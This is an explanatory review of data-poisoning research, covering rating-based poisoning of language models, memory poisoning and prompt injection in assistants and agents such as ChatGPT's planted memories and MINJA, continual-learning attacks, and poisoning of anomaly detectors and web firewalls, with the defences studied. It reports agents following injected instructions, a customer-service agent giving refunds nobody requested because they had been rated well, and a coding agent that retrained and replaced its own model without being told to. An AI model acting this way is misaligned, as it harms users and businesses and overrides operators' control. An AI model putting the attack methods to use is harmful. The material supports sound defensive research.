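Limiting users to rating text the model wrote is a weak protection, because a user's prompt influences what the model writes. An attacker can ask the model to pick one of two statements at random and repeat it, then give a thumbs-up when it repeats the false one. The provider's records then contain a false answer that the model wrote and a user liked.

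The main experiments trained on such records with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its loss is

L(θ) = E[ 1 − σ( f · β · (r − z) ) ], with r = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

- x is the prompt, y is the answer, and f is the rating, which is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, normally the model before this training.
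- r measures how much more likely training has made the answer. It is 0 if nothing has changed.
- z is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model's answers to x and the reference model's.
- β sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes. It was 0.1 in the experiments.
- σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the training data.

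When training starts, r and z are both 0, so the loss is 0.5 for every example. For an answer with a thumbs-up, the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give that answer, whether or not it is true.

A simplified calculation shows why the attack works best when the two statements are about equally likely. If the model gives the false one with probability p, the attacker can reward it in only that share of attempts. Each thumbs-up then adjusts the model's scores in proportion to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain has little room to become more likely. The average effect of an attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so each attempt is roughly 25 times as effective at 50% as at 1%.

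Getting a model to make such a choice is not difficult. According to a conference poster by the same researchers, GPT-5 gave the attacker's preferred answer 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. Nobody retrained GPT-5 on the ratings, so its result shows only that the first step works on a large commercial model.

The attacker also needs the change to carry over to other people's questions, which will not mention a random choice. A second version of the attack therefore added the ordinary question to the prompt. The model uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt, so making an answer more likely in one can make it more likely in the other.

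### The main experiment

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public preference dataset. They assembled the poisoned examples themselves to simulate an attacker. They then gave the trained model multiple-choice questions that paired a false claim with an answer the original model might have given.

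| What the attacker controlled | How often the model preferred the false claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before the attack) | 5% |
| Prompts and ratings | 51% |
| Prompts and ratings, with the ordinary question included | 65% |
| The training data itself | 97% |

Choosing at random between two options would give 50%. At 51%, then, the model no longer chose the right answer more often than the wrong one, and at 65% it usually chose the wrong one.

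A test of general knowledge would not have revealed the attack. The model scored 63.2% on TinyMMLU, a short test covering many subjects, before training on data the attacker had written, and 62.9% afterward. TinyMMLU has no questions about wags, so it was unlikely to detect the change.

The method also worked on false financial news, such as a claim that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9% in a day. The paper reports a success rate of 80.7% in multiple-choice tests, although the poster gives 86.7%. In another test, the attacker rewarded code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. The attack succeeded in 53% of cases, but the attacker had poisoned 40% of the training data.

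### Open questions and larger datasets

Users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements, and the attack was much weaker on open-ended questions. With 10,000 training examples, half of them poisoned, only 16% of answers repeated or reflected the false claims. The poster reports 11% for invented animals and 8% for financial news with large amounts of data. When the attacker wrote the training data, the figure was 93%. Preference training can therefore insert a false claim very effectively, but much of the effect is lost when users ask ordinary questions instead of the attacker's unusual prompts.

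Even the low figures may be slightly too high. GPT-4o judged the answers and was told to count any claim that treated an invented animal as real. A model that made something up about a wag, as language models sometimes do, could therefore have counted as a success.

The training method matters too. The abstract of the later ICLR version of *LLM Hypnosis* states that the effects persist under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as preferred. However, success rates with DPO reached only 11%.

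It is less clear how far honest feedback would weaken the attack. The later version of the paper reports a 73% success rate with 100 ordinary examples for each poisoned one, but an earlier version gives conflicting results. Dilution may fail because ratings of recipes and homework help contain no information about wags, so they do not contradict the attacker's ratings. Hillel and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that the success of poisoning depends on the number of malicious examples, not their share of the data.

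The difference is large for a company that trains on a million ratings. An attacker who needs to poison 10% of them must supply 100,000 ratings, and one who needs 1% must supply 10,000. If success depends on the number of poisoned ratings and not their percentage, 200 might be enough. That would be 0.02% of the total, 50 times more dilute than the 1-in-100 mixture.

### What would differ in a commercial product

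Hillel and colleagues repeated their tests on a second model, Qwen 2.5, but it also had only 7 billion weights. In the earlier version of the paper, they acknowledge that the tests covered just two factual prompts, four headlines and one coding fault, and that companies may already filter feedback in ways that would stop the attack. They contacted major providers but tested no defences.

Commercial training also combines ratings with other reward signals, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. A signal for correctness could penalise the false claim, but only if the scoring system detected that it was false. Cursor's Composer learns partly from whether users keep its edits, so an attacker would have to accept bad code repeatedly instead of pressing a button.

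The experiments show that ratings alone can change what a model treats as fact, but not how hard it would be to do this to ChatGPT or Composer. The insecure-code result is the most relevant to Composer, though it required poisoning a larger share of the data than one user of a popular product could realistically manage.

### Poisoning the reward with prompts alone

Some attackers may not need to rate anything. Many companies train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much people would like an answer, and use its scores in place of human ratings. The company then trains the language model to maximise

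R = r(x, y) − λ · KL(new model ‖ original model)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and λ sets its strength.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, looked for mistakes in the reward model, which still gives some toxic answers high scores. An attacker can exploit this without editing any answers or scores, by writing prompts that lead the model to produce such answers whenever a particular name appears. Training then rewards those answers, and the model learns to associate the name with abuse.

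They tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and on three smaller models, using two sets of prompts and three reward models. Ten simulated malicious users supplied 1% of the prompts. When the chosen name appeared, the toxicity of the answers rose by 26.5% to 226.9%, depending on the setup. Without the name, toxicity stayed low, so routine safety tests would probably miss the change.

These increases are relative, so they can sound larger than they are. If an answer's toxicity score started at 0.05, even a 226.9% rise would bring it only to about 0.16. The 1% share is still much closer to what a small group could manage than the 10% to 50% in most of the *LLM Hypnosis* tests. The two attacks also have different aims, and making a model ruder about a name is easier than teaching it a specific false fact.

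### Poisoning one batch in continual learning

A model that learns in stages may be more vulnerable than one that trains on all its data at once. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that learn a series of tasks, each with new categories, without storing old images. The assumed attacker controls the images in one task and cannot see the model or the other tasks.

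The attacker leaves every label correct and only degrades the images, for example by blurring them. In one version, the attacker blurs the images in only half the categories. The classifier can then use the blur to tell the two halves apart, so it needs to learn less about what the objects look like.

The researchers divided a standard set of images into five tasks of two categories each and poisoned the third task. They compared joint training, which uses all the data at once, with Learning without Forgetting, a continual learning method designed to preserve the model's earlier responses.

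| Final accuracy | Joint training, clean | Joint training, poisoned | Continual learning, clean | Continual learning, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier categories | 93.4% | 93.8% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Poisoned task | 93.6% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 41.9% |
| Later categories | 92.4% | 92.7% | 63.9% | 50.2% |
| All categories | 93.1% | 83.8% | 60.5% | 46.0% |

In joint training, the damage stayed within the poisoned task, but in continual learning it spread to categories the model learned before and after that task, because no clean images from other tasks were there to counteract the bad ones. On a harder set with 100 categories, blurring or otherwise degrading every image in one ten-category task reduced overall accuracy from 48.8% to 39.1%. With another continual learning method, accuracy fell only from 33.9% to 32.9%, though that method was far less accurate to begin with.

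The attacker has to control most of the data in a task. Degrading only 80% of the images in the affected categories, instead of all of them, made the attack much less effective. But one task can be a small part of all the data a model ever sees, so the attack's success depends on the attacker's share of a single batch.

This is a reason to worry about very frequent updates. Suppose a company collects a million ratings over 20 days, and an attacker contributes 1,000 of them. In one large update, the attacker's ratings are 0.1% of the data. If the company instead updates every five hours, each of the 96 batches has about 10,400 ratings, and an attacker who submits all 1,000 in one batch supplies almost 10% of it. That is still far below the share Pawlak and colleagues needed, and their results concern images, not ratings.

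Checking accuracy after each task did not reveal the attack. The defender usually sets aside part of the new data for testing, so the test images are degraded too and the model appears to do well on them.

Pawlak and colleagues propose saving a checkpoint before each task and measuring how much training changes the model's internal responses. If the change exceeds a limit set with an early task that the defender assumes is clean, the system rolls back to the checkpoint and skips the task. This caught 80% of attacks that degraded every category and 60% of those that degraded half of them. Since 8% of the tasks in their test set were poisoned, the overall accuracy they report implies that about half the alarms for the first attack and two-thirds of those for the second would have been false. Each false alarm would also discard useful training data.

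Keeping a store of old, clean examples also counters the attack because it makes training more like joint training. Later updates are a less reliable remedy, since some attacks are designed to survive them. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* introduces two such attacks, one of which needs to influence only a single task.

### Limiting each user's influence

A provider can cap the number of ratings it uses from each account. If it accepts at most five per update, someone who needs 200 poisoned examples has to run 40 accounts. The cap helps less if accounts are easy to create. Counting only paid or long-established accounts would make the attack harder, but it would also exclude many honest users.

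A cap on an attacker's share of all ratings does little to protect an obscure subject, where the attacker may be the only person giving feedback. The provider could instead require several unrelated accounts to agree before their ratings affect what the model says about a subject. The model would then learn more slowly about new or specialised subjects, where honest corrections may be most useful.

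### Filtering ratings and using annotators

Filters that look for particular phrases would probably fail, because the attack by Hillel and colleagues worked at least as well with a mixture of prompt wordings as with a single one. A more promising filter would discard ratings of answers that mostly repeat the user's own text, but it would also discard some honest feedback, such as ratings of a corrected paragraph. Filtering ratings would not stop the attack by Chen and colleagues, which relies on prompts alone, so the provider would also have to inspect prompts.

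Trained annotators could review examples and reject the bad ones, but random checks work only when poisoning is common. If 200 of 2,000 examples are poisoned, a random check of 100 would almost certainly find some. If 200 of a million are poisoned, a random check of 1,000 would miss them all about 82% of the time. Annotators would do better to focus on answers that make new factual claims or change security settings in code. Once they find a poisoned example, the provider also needs a log of which ratings went into which update.

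Annotators can be dishonest too. *RLHFPoison*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, describes an attack in which an annotator changes the ranking of candidate answers to steer the model. Having two people independently review each disputed example would reduce this risk but roughly double the cost.

A developer could also test the finished model. *POISONBENCH* (2024) measures how well language models resist poisoned preference data, including attempts to insert chosen content. Its results could help a developer choose a more resistant model or training method, but they cannot show whether a particular week's ratings contain an attack. To check for one, the developer could ask the old and new checkpoints the questions from the new feedback and have annotators review any answers that changed.

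### Certified bounds on adaptive poisoning

An attacker who can see each new version of a model can use it to adjust their next ratings. A defence that works against a fixed set of bad data may fail against this adaptive poisoning. A certified bound limits the damage from any sequence of ratings, including ones that respond to earlier results.

For a simple system, the bound takes only a few lines. Suppose the system keeps a running average of ratings between 0 and 1, and attackers supply at most a share a of each batch. After each batch,

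new average = (1 − η) · old average + η · batch average

where η is the weight given to the latest batch. Attackers can shift a batch average by at most a. If they have already shifted the running average by d, the next shift is at most (1 − η)d + ηa. Starting from zero, this never exceeds a. Attackers who supply 5% of the ratings can therefore move the average by at most 5 percentage points, however cleverly they react.

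This reasoning assumes that honest users give the same ratings whatever the attackers do. But poisoned ratings change a language model's answers, so honest users then rate different answers. The effect of a rating on billions of weights is also far more complicated than its effect on an average.

Differential privacy still provides a bound for such models. If it limits each account's influence on an update to ε, replacing one account's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. For k accounts working together over T updates, the limit is e^(kTε), even if the attackers see every checkpoint before choosing their next ratings.

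The guarantee weakens quickly with more accounts and updates. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the model would have a 1% chance of adopting a false claim without any attack. In a single update, one account could raise this to at most 1.1%, but 40 accounts could raise it to up to 55%. Over two updates, the bound for 40 accounts exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A model that updates every five hours would reach that point the same day. The provider can choose a smaller ε, but this requires more random noise in training, so the model also learns less from honest users.

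## False and harmful memories in AI assistants and agents

Dishonest ratings work by changing a model's weights, but false text in an assistant's stored notes can influence its later answers without changing the weights. The same applies to agents, which are language models that use software tools for tasks such as reading email, searching the web or changing files.

### How a memory forms and where false text gets in

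Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, divide an agent's work into sessions, each covering one task. In simplified form,

notes used in session t = retrieve(M_{t−1}, request t)

M_t = update(M_{t−1}, record of session t)

where M_t is the memory after session t. The agent searches its memory for notes that seem relevant to the user's request and reads them along with the request. It then does the task. Afterwards, the memory system turns the record of the session into new notes, which it may shorten, merge or link to older ones.

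Untrusted text usually enters through a web page, email or document that the agent reads during a task. When the model follows instructions in that text, this is called prompt injection. The update step can then make the effect last. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the claim as a preference and apply it to every later invoice.

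False text can also come from another user, if several people share one memory, or from someone who can edit the store directly.

### The false memories in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to most users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that outsiders could plant false memories in it. *ChatGPT*, on his blog Embrace The Red, examines how this can be done through connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* recounts how he got ChatGPT to store false memories that a user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted the Earth was flat. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue, not a security concern.

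In June, Rehberger combined a planted memory with an older weakness in ChatGPT's macOS app. The app could load images from outside servers, and a request for an image can carry text to the server that hosts it. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains that the planted memory contained an instruction to send out the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies through these requests. ChatGPT added the memory to every new conversation, so the leak continued long after the user left the malicious page.

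OpenAI had known about the image route since April 2023 and had partly blocked it in the web version in December 2023. It fixed the macOS app in September 2024. The fix protected confidentiality by closing the route by which data left, but it did not restore integrity. Rehberger wrote that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store any memory. The security company Tenable, which first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, found that comments on popular websites could plant memories through ChatGPT's search function and extract them. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* states that no solution was yet in place.

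### Companies that plant recommendations

By 2026, businesses were trying to plant memories in AI assistants as a form of advertising. Researchers at Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts written for this purpose. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the businesses sold security products. Free software for making such links was already available.

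Companies usually planted the instructions through a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts added whole passages of marketing copy.

These figures count attempts, and they show that companies are willing to do this openly. Microsoft did not report how many assistants stored the memories or how many recommendations changed as a result. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

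### Poisoning an agent's stored examples

ChatGPT added its saved memories to every conversation, but many agents retrieve only a few. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings are close together. If E(q) is the embedding of the user's request and E(k) that of a stored entry, their similarity is

E(q) · E(k) / (|E(q)| |E(k)|)

and the agent reads the entries with the highest values. A poisoned entry therefore has to rank above genuine ones before it can do anything.

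Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, solved this problem for an attacker who can write to the memory directly. They searched for a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it to a region of the embedding space where the only nearby entries are the attacker's. Requests without the phrase still retrieve genuine entries. They tested the method on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health records agent, with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. The agents retrieved a poisoned entry in 82% of cases and the attack succeeded from start to finish in 63%, while performance on normal requests fell by less than 1%. The abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate, not the rate for the full attack.

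The attacker also needs the trigger phrase to appear in the victim's request. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their attack, MINJA, assumes that all of an agent's users share one memory, and the attacker only sends the agent questions. In their medical example, the questions lead the agent to write in its reasoning that one patient's data are now stored under another patient's number. The agent saves this reasoning as an example of how to answer. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves this reasoning and looks up the other patient instead.

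Across three agents, MINJA placed its records in memory in 98.2% of attempts and produced the intended false reasoning in 76.8%. In the assumed design, the agent uses feedback from the user, here the attacker, to decide whether to keep a record. If each user had a private memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account.

### What genuine memories do to an attack

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of MINJA's success came from attacking nearly empty memories. They repeated the medical attack with six genuine records already in memory, two of them about the targeted patient.

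| Model | Attack success, empty memory | Attack success, six genuine records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% |

The agent retrieved only three records for each question, so genuine records about the same patient could displace the false ones. With Llama, the false records still got in almost every time, but the model followed the genuine ones. *SMSR* (2026) analyses the same dilution effect formally and proposes a defence with a mathematical guarantee.

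The experiment was small, with one pair of patients and one question. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the attack, but 50 attempts can't give a success rate of 6.67%, which would fit one success in 15.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of earlier memories on a larger scale by filling five memory systems with an average of 48 conversations each before exposing the agent to a poisoned text. Every system retrieved the poison less often than it did without this history. In Letta, the poison no longer affected any later task. In Memora, it affected only 5% of later tasks, but those tasks were spread over 45% of the runs.

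The two results may differ because the genuine records in the medical test concerned the same patient and competed directly with the false ones, while the earlier conversations in the larger test were mostly about other things. An attacker who picks a subject that isn't in the memory would face little competition from genuine records.

### One poisoned text, followed through later tasks

In the main MemoryDojo experiments, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna started with an empty memory. The researchers built 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and in each they added a malicious instruction only to one piece of text that the agent read during the first task. They then counted the runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task, where the instruction could reach it only through memory. In a second version of the test, another model had refined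 the instruction's wording against each memory system.

| Memory system | Poison stored | Runs with a later task affected | With refined wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 46% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | 98% | 39% | 67% |

The second column refers to the original wording. Mem0 stored the poison less often, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest. Graphiti stored it almost every time but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the full text, but the short facts it returned left out the malicious part.

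Extraction gives limited protection. Refined wording raised Mem0's storage rate to 77%, and *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack designed to survive systems that keep only selected facts. In longer sequences that mixed the four kinds of task, the poison's effect faded in four systems. But Letta, which supplies a small core memory to every task, still carried out the attacker's aim in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

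Language models judged these outcomes, and the tasks ran in simulated environments, so the percentages are more useful for comparing memory designs than for predicting losses in a real office.

### Checking where a memory came from

A memory system that keeps whatever seems useful will keep poison, because attackers write it to look useful. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, therefore subtract a penalty for doubtful provenance. Their system, CURATOR, gives each entry m the score

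score(m) = (V − λH) / b

- V is the entry's expected value for future tasks.
- H is its expected harm, the sum of two risks: that the entry is too specific to an old task, and that it comes from a doubtful source.
- λ sets how much harm counts, and was 1 by default.
- b is the entry's size in bytes, because the system is meant for devices with little memory.

The provenance risk is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the entry's source (outside, another agent or the agent's own work), how far the entry has reinforced itself across sessions, and how closely it resembles an instruction. The developers fix the weights of these factors in advance, so attackers cannot retrain them.

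Suppose a genuine tip has a value of 0.6 and a harm of 0.2, while a poisoned one has a value of 0.8 and a harm of 0.9. A filter based only on value would rank the poisoned tip higher. With λ at 1, the genuine tip scores 0.4 before division by size and the poisoned one scores −0.1, so a threshold of zero admits only the genuine tip.

In tests on small language models, attacks succeeded about 80% of the time without the provenance penalty and never with it, whether the attacker supplied two poisoned entries or fifteen. The penalty barely changed accuracy on ordinary tasks. On physical devices that exchanged memories over a wireless link, attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time without the penalty and 2% to 3% of the time with it. Attacks succeeded 85% of the time against two systems that link related memories, compared with 75% against an undefended store, because the links gave the agent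 more ways to reach a poisoned entry.

The result was perfect because poisoned entries could enter only through the check, which rejected every one the researchers tried. When they let the attacker forge an entry's origin to make it appear to come from the agent's own work, the attack success rate rose to 30% with fifteen poisoned entries. The check still caught many forgeries because they read like instructions. Forgeries phrased as plain facts might succeed more often.

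Some attacks work without forgery. Microsoft's "Summarize with AI" links deliver the planted text as the user's own message, which a provenance check would normally trust. MINJA gets the agent to write the false record itself. A useful provenance label would therefore have to list who wrote an entry and everything the agent had read when it wrote it.

Checks on individual entries can also miss the attack described in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), in which every stored experience is harmless by itself but the combination is harmful. Other defences compare retrieved memories and look for one that disagrees with the rest. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that one such method cannot be used on memories that consist of separate facts, because it compares lines of reasoning. Thresholds are also difficult to choose. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues found that the threshold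 for their trust scores could reject every entry if it was too strict and miss subtle attacks if it was too loose.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent's own experience can make it less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights. The agent worked through a standard set of programming problems three times and wrote summaries of the strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, both with and without access to these summaries.

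| | Without memories | With memories |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining 25% of cases with memories, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Nobody had planted any of the memories, and the model's weights were the same in both tests. The memories contained advice about solving programming problems, so a reviewer looking for malicious entries would probably have found none.

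Shao and colleagues also gave several leading models records of past actions and the feedback each action had received. In one example, a customer service agent had received good ratings after giving refunds, and it began to offer refunds that nobody had requested. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models chose an action that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business. The researchers wrote the 40 cases by hand to include such an action, so the figure does not measure how often models make this choice in practice. The pattern resembles GPT-4o's flattery, but here a few stored examples were enough to produce it without training.

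Agents that trained themselves also became less safe. Models that learned from tasks they had made up did worse on safety tests afterwards. Researchers tested two of these models every 10 steps over 200 training steps and found that the decline was gradual. An agent that operates a computer lost its tendency to refuse harmful requests and no longer avoided phishing sites.

The systems in the experiments above were built to train themselves. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, reports controlled experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task, without being told to, retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and future copies of the agent.

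### Is a bad memory easier to repair than a bad lesson in the weights?

Most assistants let users read their saved memories and delete any they do not recognise. A model's weights contain no such list, and further training may not remove a bad lesson from them. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues cite earlier research in which deceptive behaviour persisted in language models after safety training.

Clearing the memory is also a dependable remedy when the weights have not changed. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused 99.4% of harmful requests without its memories, so deleting them should restore that rate. The agents that had trained themselves would have to be restored from an earlier checkpoint. In both cases, the operator loses everything useful that the system learned after the point to which it is reset.

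In MemoryDojo, agents often copied the poison into new entries or older, harmless ones during later tasks. This casts doubt on the supposed advantage of memory, that an operator can remove one bad entry and keep the rest. The table shows how often at least one of these later copies was present when an agent retrieved poison.

| Memory system | Original wording | Refined wording |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 40% | 63% |
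| Graphiti | 18% | 37% |
| Letta | 23% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 22% | 46% |
| Memora | 38% | 52% |

If an operator had deleted only the first poisoned entry from A-MEM, a copy would still have reached the agent in at least 40 of every 100 such tasks. The number could be higher, since removing the original might make room for a copy that previously ranked too low. MemoryDojo also leaves retrieved notes out of the record it saves after each session, so a product that saved them would probably produce more copies.

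An operator who wants to delete selectively needs a log of which entries the agent had read when it wrote each new one. Suppose a false entry influenced 12 sessions and the agent wrote three notes after each. The operator then has 36 suspect notes to check, plus any that the agent wrote after reading those. Without a log, the operator must either search for similar text, which can miss a reworded copy, or restore a version of the memory saved before the first poisoned entry. The same problem affects defensive tools that store lessons from attacks.

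Selective deletion also requires knowing which entry is bad. This is feasible when a memory names an unfamiliar company as a trusted source, but much harder when the harm comes from a combination of individually harmless entries, or from sound programming advice that also weakens refusals. In those cases memory loses most of its advantage, and the operator has to clear or restore the whole store.

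Memory is easier to repair than model weights when there is one store, a recognisable bad entry and a record of what came from it. For a product with millions of users, weights can be easier to repair; OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o reached everyone in about a day. Private memories are separate for each user. Microsoft advises users to check their own and delete anything suspicious, but someone who clicked a summary button weeks earlier may have no reason to look.

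## Security tools that learn from hostile traffic

Some security tools keep learning after release, partly from data that attackers supply. If a tool learns what normal activity looks like and blocks the rest, an attacker can compromise its integrity by feeding it misleading examples until an attack passes as normal. If a tool instead learns from attacks and blocks whatever resembles them, an attacker can reduce availability by staging an attack that leads the tool to block legitimate work as well.

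### How far an attacker can move an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector flags activity that differs from what it has seen before. Nelson and Joseph analysed the poisoning of a simple anomaly detector in 2006, and Rubinstein and colleagues studied gradual poisoning of network anomaly detectors in 2009. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), Kloft and Laskov calculated how far an attacker can shift what a detector treats as normal when it keeps updating and gradually forgets old data.

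Their detector represents each web request as a point, with similar requests close together. It keeps track of the centre of these points and flags any request that lies more than a fixed radius away. After each request it accepts, it updates the centre:

new centre = old centre + (1/n) · (new point − old centre)

Here n is the size of the training window, so a larger n makes the centre move more slowly. The attacker sends requests that lie just inside the radius, on the side nearest the intended attack. Each request moves the centre slightly towards the attack, and eventually the detector accepts the attack.

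The detector rejects anything more than one radius from the current centre, so each malicious request can move the centre by at most 1/n of a radius. An attacker who supplied all the traffic could move it three radii with 3n requests. If the detector never discarded old data, moving the centre D radii would take at least n(e^D − 1) requests, or about 19n for three radii. But it would also adapt more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic.

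Honest traffic limits the attacker because it pulls the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the requests, and the honest ones still average out at the original centre. When the centre has moved D radii, the next request changes D by an average of

(1/n) · [ν − (1 − ν)D]

The first term is the attacker's push. The second is the pull of honest traffic, which gets stronger as the centre moves away. The two balance when

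D = ν / (1 − ν)

The average displacement never exceeds this limit, however long the attack lasts. If the attacker supplies 5% of the traffic, the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii, so an attack would have to lie within 1.053 radii of the original centre to get through. At 50%, the limit is one radius, and attacks up to two radii away could get through. An attacker would need a third of the traffic to move the centre by half a radius.

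For a running average of ratings between 0 and 1, the limit was the attackers' share. The limit is higher here because each new malicious request can lie a full radius beyond the centre's current position, whereas a rating cannot exceed 1.

The formula also assumes that the detector accepts every honest request, an assumption Kloft and Laskov call artificial. As the centre moves, some honest requests fall outside the radius. The detector stops learning from them, so the attacker's share of the data it still learns from grows. If honest requests are spread symmetrically around the original centre, a shift of one radius would exclude about half of them or more.

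The researchers therefore add a limit α on false alarms. If the detector rejects more than this share of honest traffic, the operator restores a safe version and temporarily switches learning off. The bound becomes

D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With 5% of the traffic and a 1% limit on false alarms, this gives 0.063 radii, only slightly more than before. An attacker could still trigger the reset to stop the detector from adapting, but this would not get an attack through.

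As with ratings on an obscure subject, an attacker's share of the training data is largest where there is little honest data. An operator who trains a separate detector for each page of a website would therefore leave the rarely used pages more exposed.

### Web-firewall rules learned from live traffic

Averaging dilutes a small amount of poisoned data, but a tool that learns a list of permitted inputs may not have this protection. *WAPP* (2026), from the Egyptian security company Cyshield and a Coventry University branch in Egypt, tests this on web application firewalls, which check requests before they reach a website.

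Most web application firewalls look for signs of known attacks. WAPP instead learns what each field on a site normally contains and blocks everything else. If usernames contain only letters and digits, for example, it can block an attack that needs a quotation mark, even if the attack is new. In one test, 5 of 11 disguised attacks got past a standard set of signature rules. The learned rules blocked all five in both a search box and a page-number field, and let through two normal requests.

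Attackers may already be sending requests while the firewall is learning. If their requests contain quotation marks, the learned rule may permit quotation marks. The researchers tested this on the username field of a deliberately vulnerable practice site, using 990 genuine training requests and no filter on the training data. They assumed that the poisoned requests had already passed the existing firewall.

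| Poisoned share of training data | Approximate number of poisoned requests | Attacks the learned rule let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |

The researchers rate the username field as "degraded" at 0.2% poisoning and "broken" at 0.5%. The rule blocked no legitimate usernames in the test at any level of poisoning, so users would have had no reason to complain. A comment field was broken even without poisoning. The learned rule let through 30% of attacks there, because comments and attacks share much of their punctuation.

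### What trust filtering changes

WAPP can apply seven checks to the traffic it learns from. They discard requests that the existing firewall flagged or the site rejected, and they require at least 50 observations from at least 50 IP addresses, spread over 12 hours or more. An optional check limits how much each address contributes. The last check allows a special character in a field only if it appears in at least 90% of the values seen there.

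The researchers tested the checks on a different application, with 1,080 genuine and 116 poisoned training requests. For comparison, they tested a 2003 method by Kruegel and Vigna.

| | No filter | 2003 method | All seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that let through at least one attack | 73% | 55% | 11% |
| Attacks let through | 35% | 29% | 9% |
| Resilience score | 53% | 62% | 90% |

The resilience score is 1 minus the harmonic mean of the first two rows, so a score of 90% does not mean the rules blocked 90% of attacks.

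Removing the 90% frequency requirement lowered the score to 77%, while removing any other single check did not lower it. The requirement makes poisoning harder because an attacker must submit far more values than genuine users do. If 1,000 genuine values contain no quotation marks, an attacker would have to add 9,000 values with quotation marks before the rule permitted them. In a test with an attacker who used 60 addresses over more than 12 hours, the target character never appeared in more than half of the values, so the rule never permitted it.

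The same requirement makes the firewall block many honest users. With the default checks on, no attacks got through in either field tested, even with 10% of the training data poisoned. But the rules also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in the test. They rejected "Great product, arrived on time!" because only 47% of the genuine comments contained a comma and only 20% an exclamation mark.

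In a further test, lowering the requirement from 90% to 10% reduced the number of legitimate usernames blocked from 28 of 43 to none, and the rule still stopped all 13 attacks. But a lower requirement also helps the poisoner, who would need only about 111 bad values for every 1,000 good ones instead of 9,000. The attacker with 60 addresses, whose character reached 50% in some tests, could have met the 10% requirement. The researchers tried settings between 70% and 95% on poisoned data but did not report a poisoning test at 10%.

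Rules that a language model wrote from clean traffic blocked none of 50 legitimate usernames, while those from WAPP's statistical method blocked 38. Both sets of rules stopped all ten attacks on the username field. On the comment field, the language model's rules let through two of ten attacks and the statistical rules let through none.

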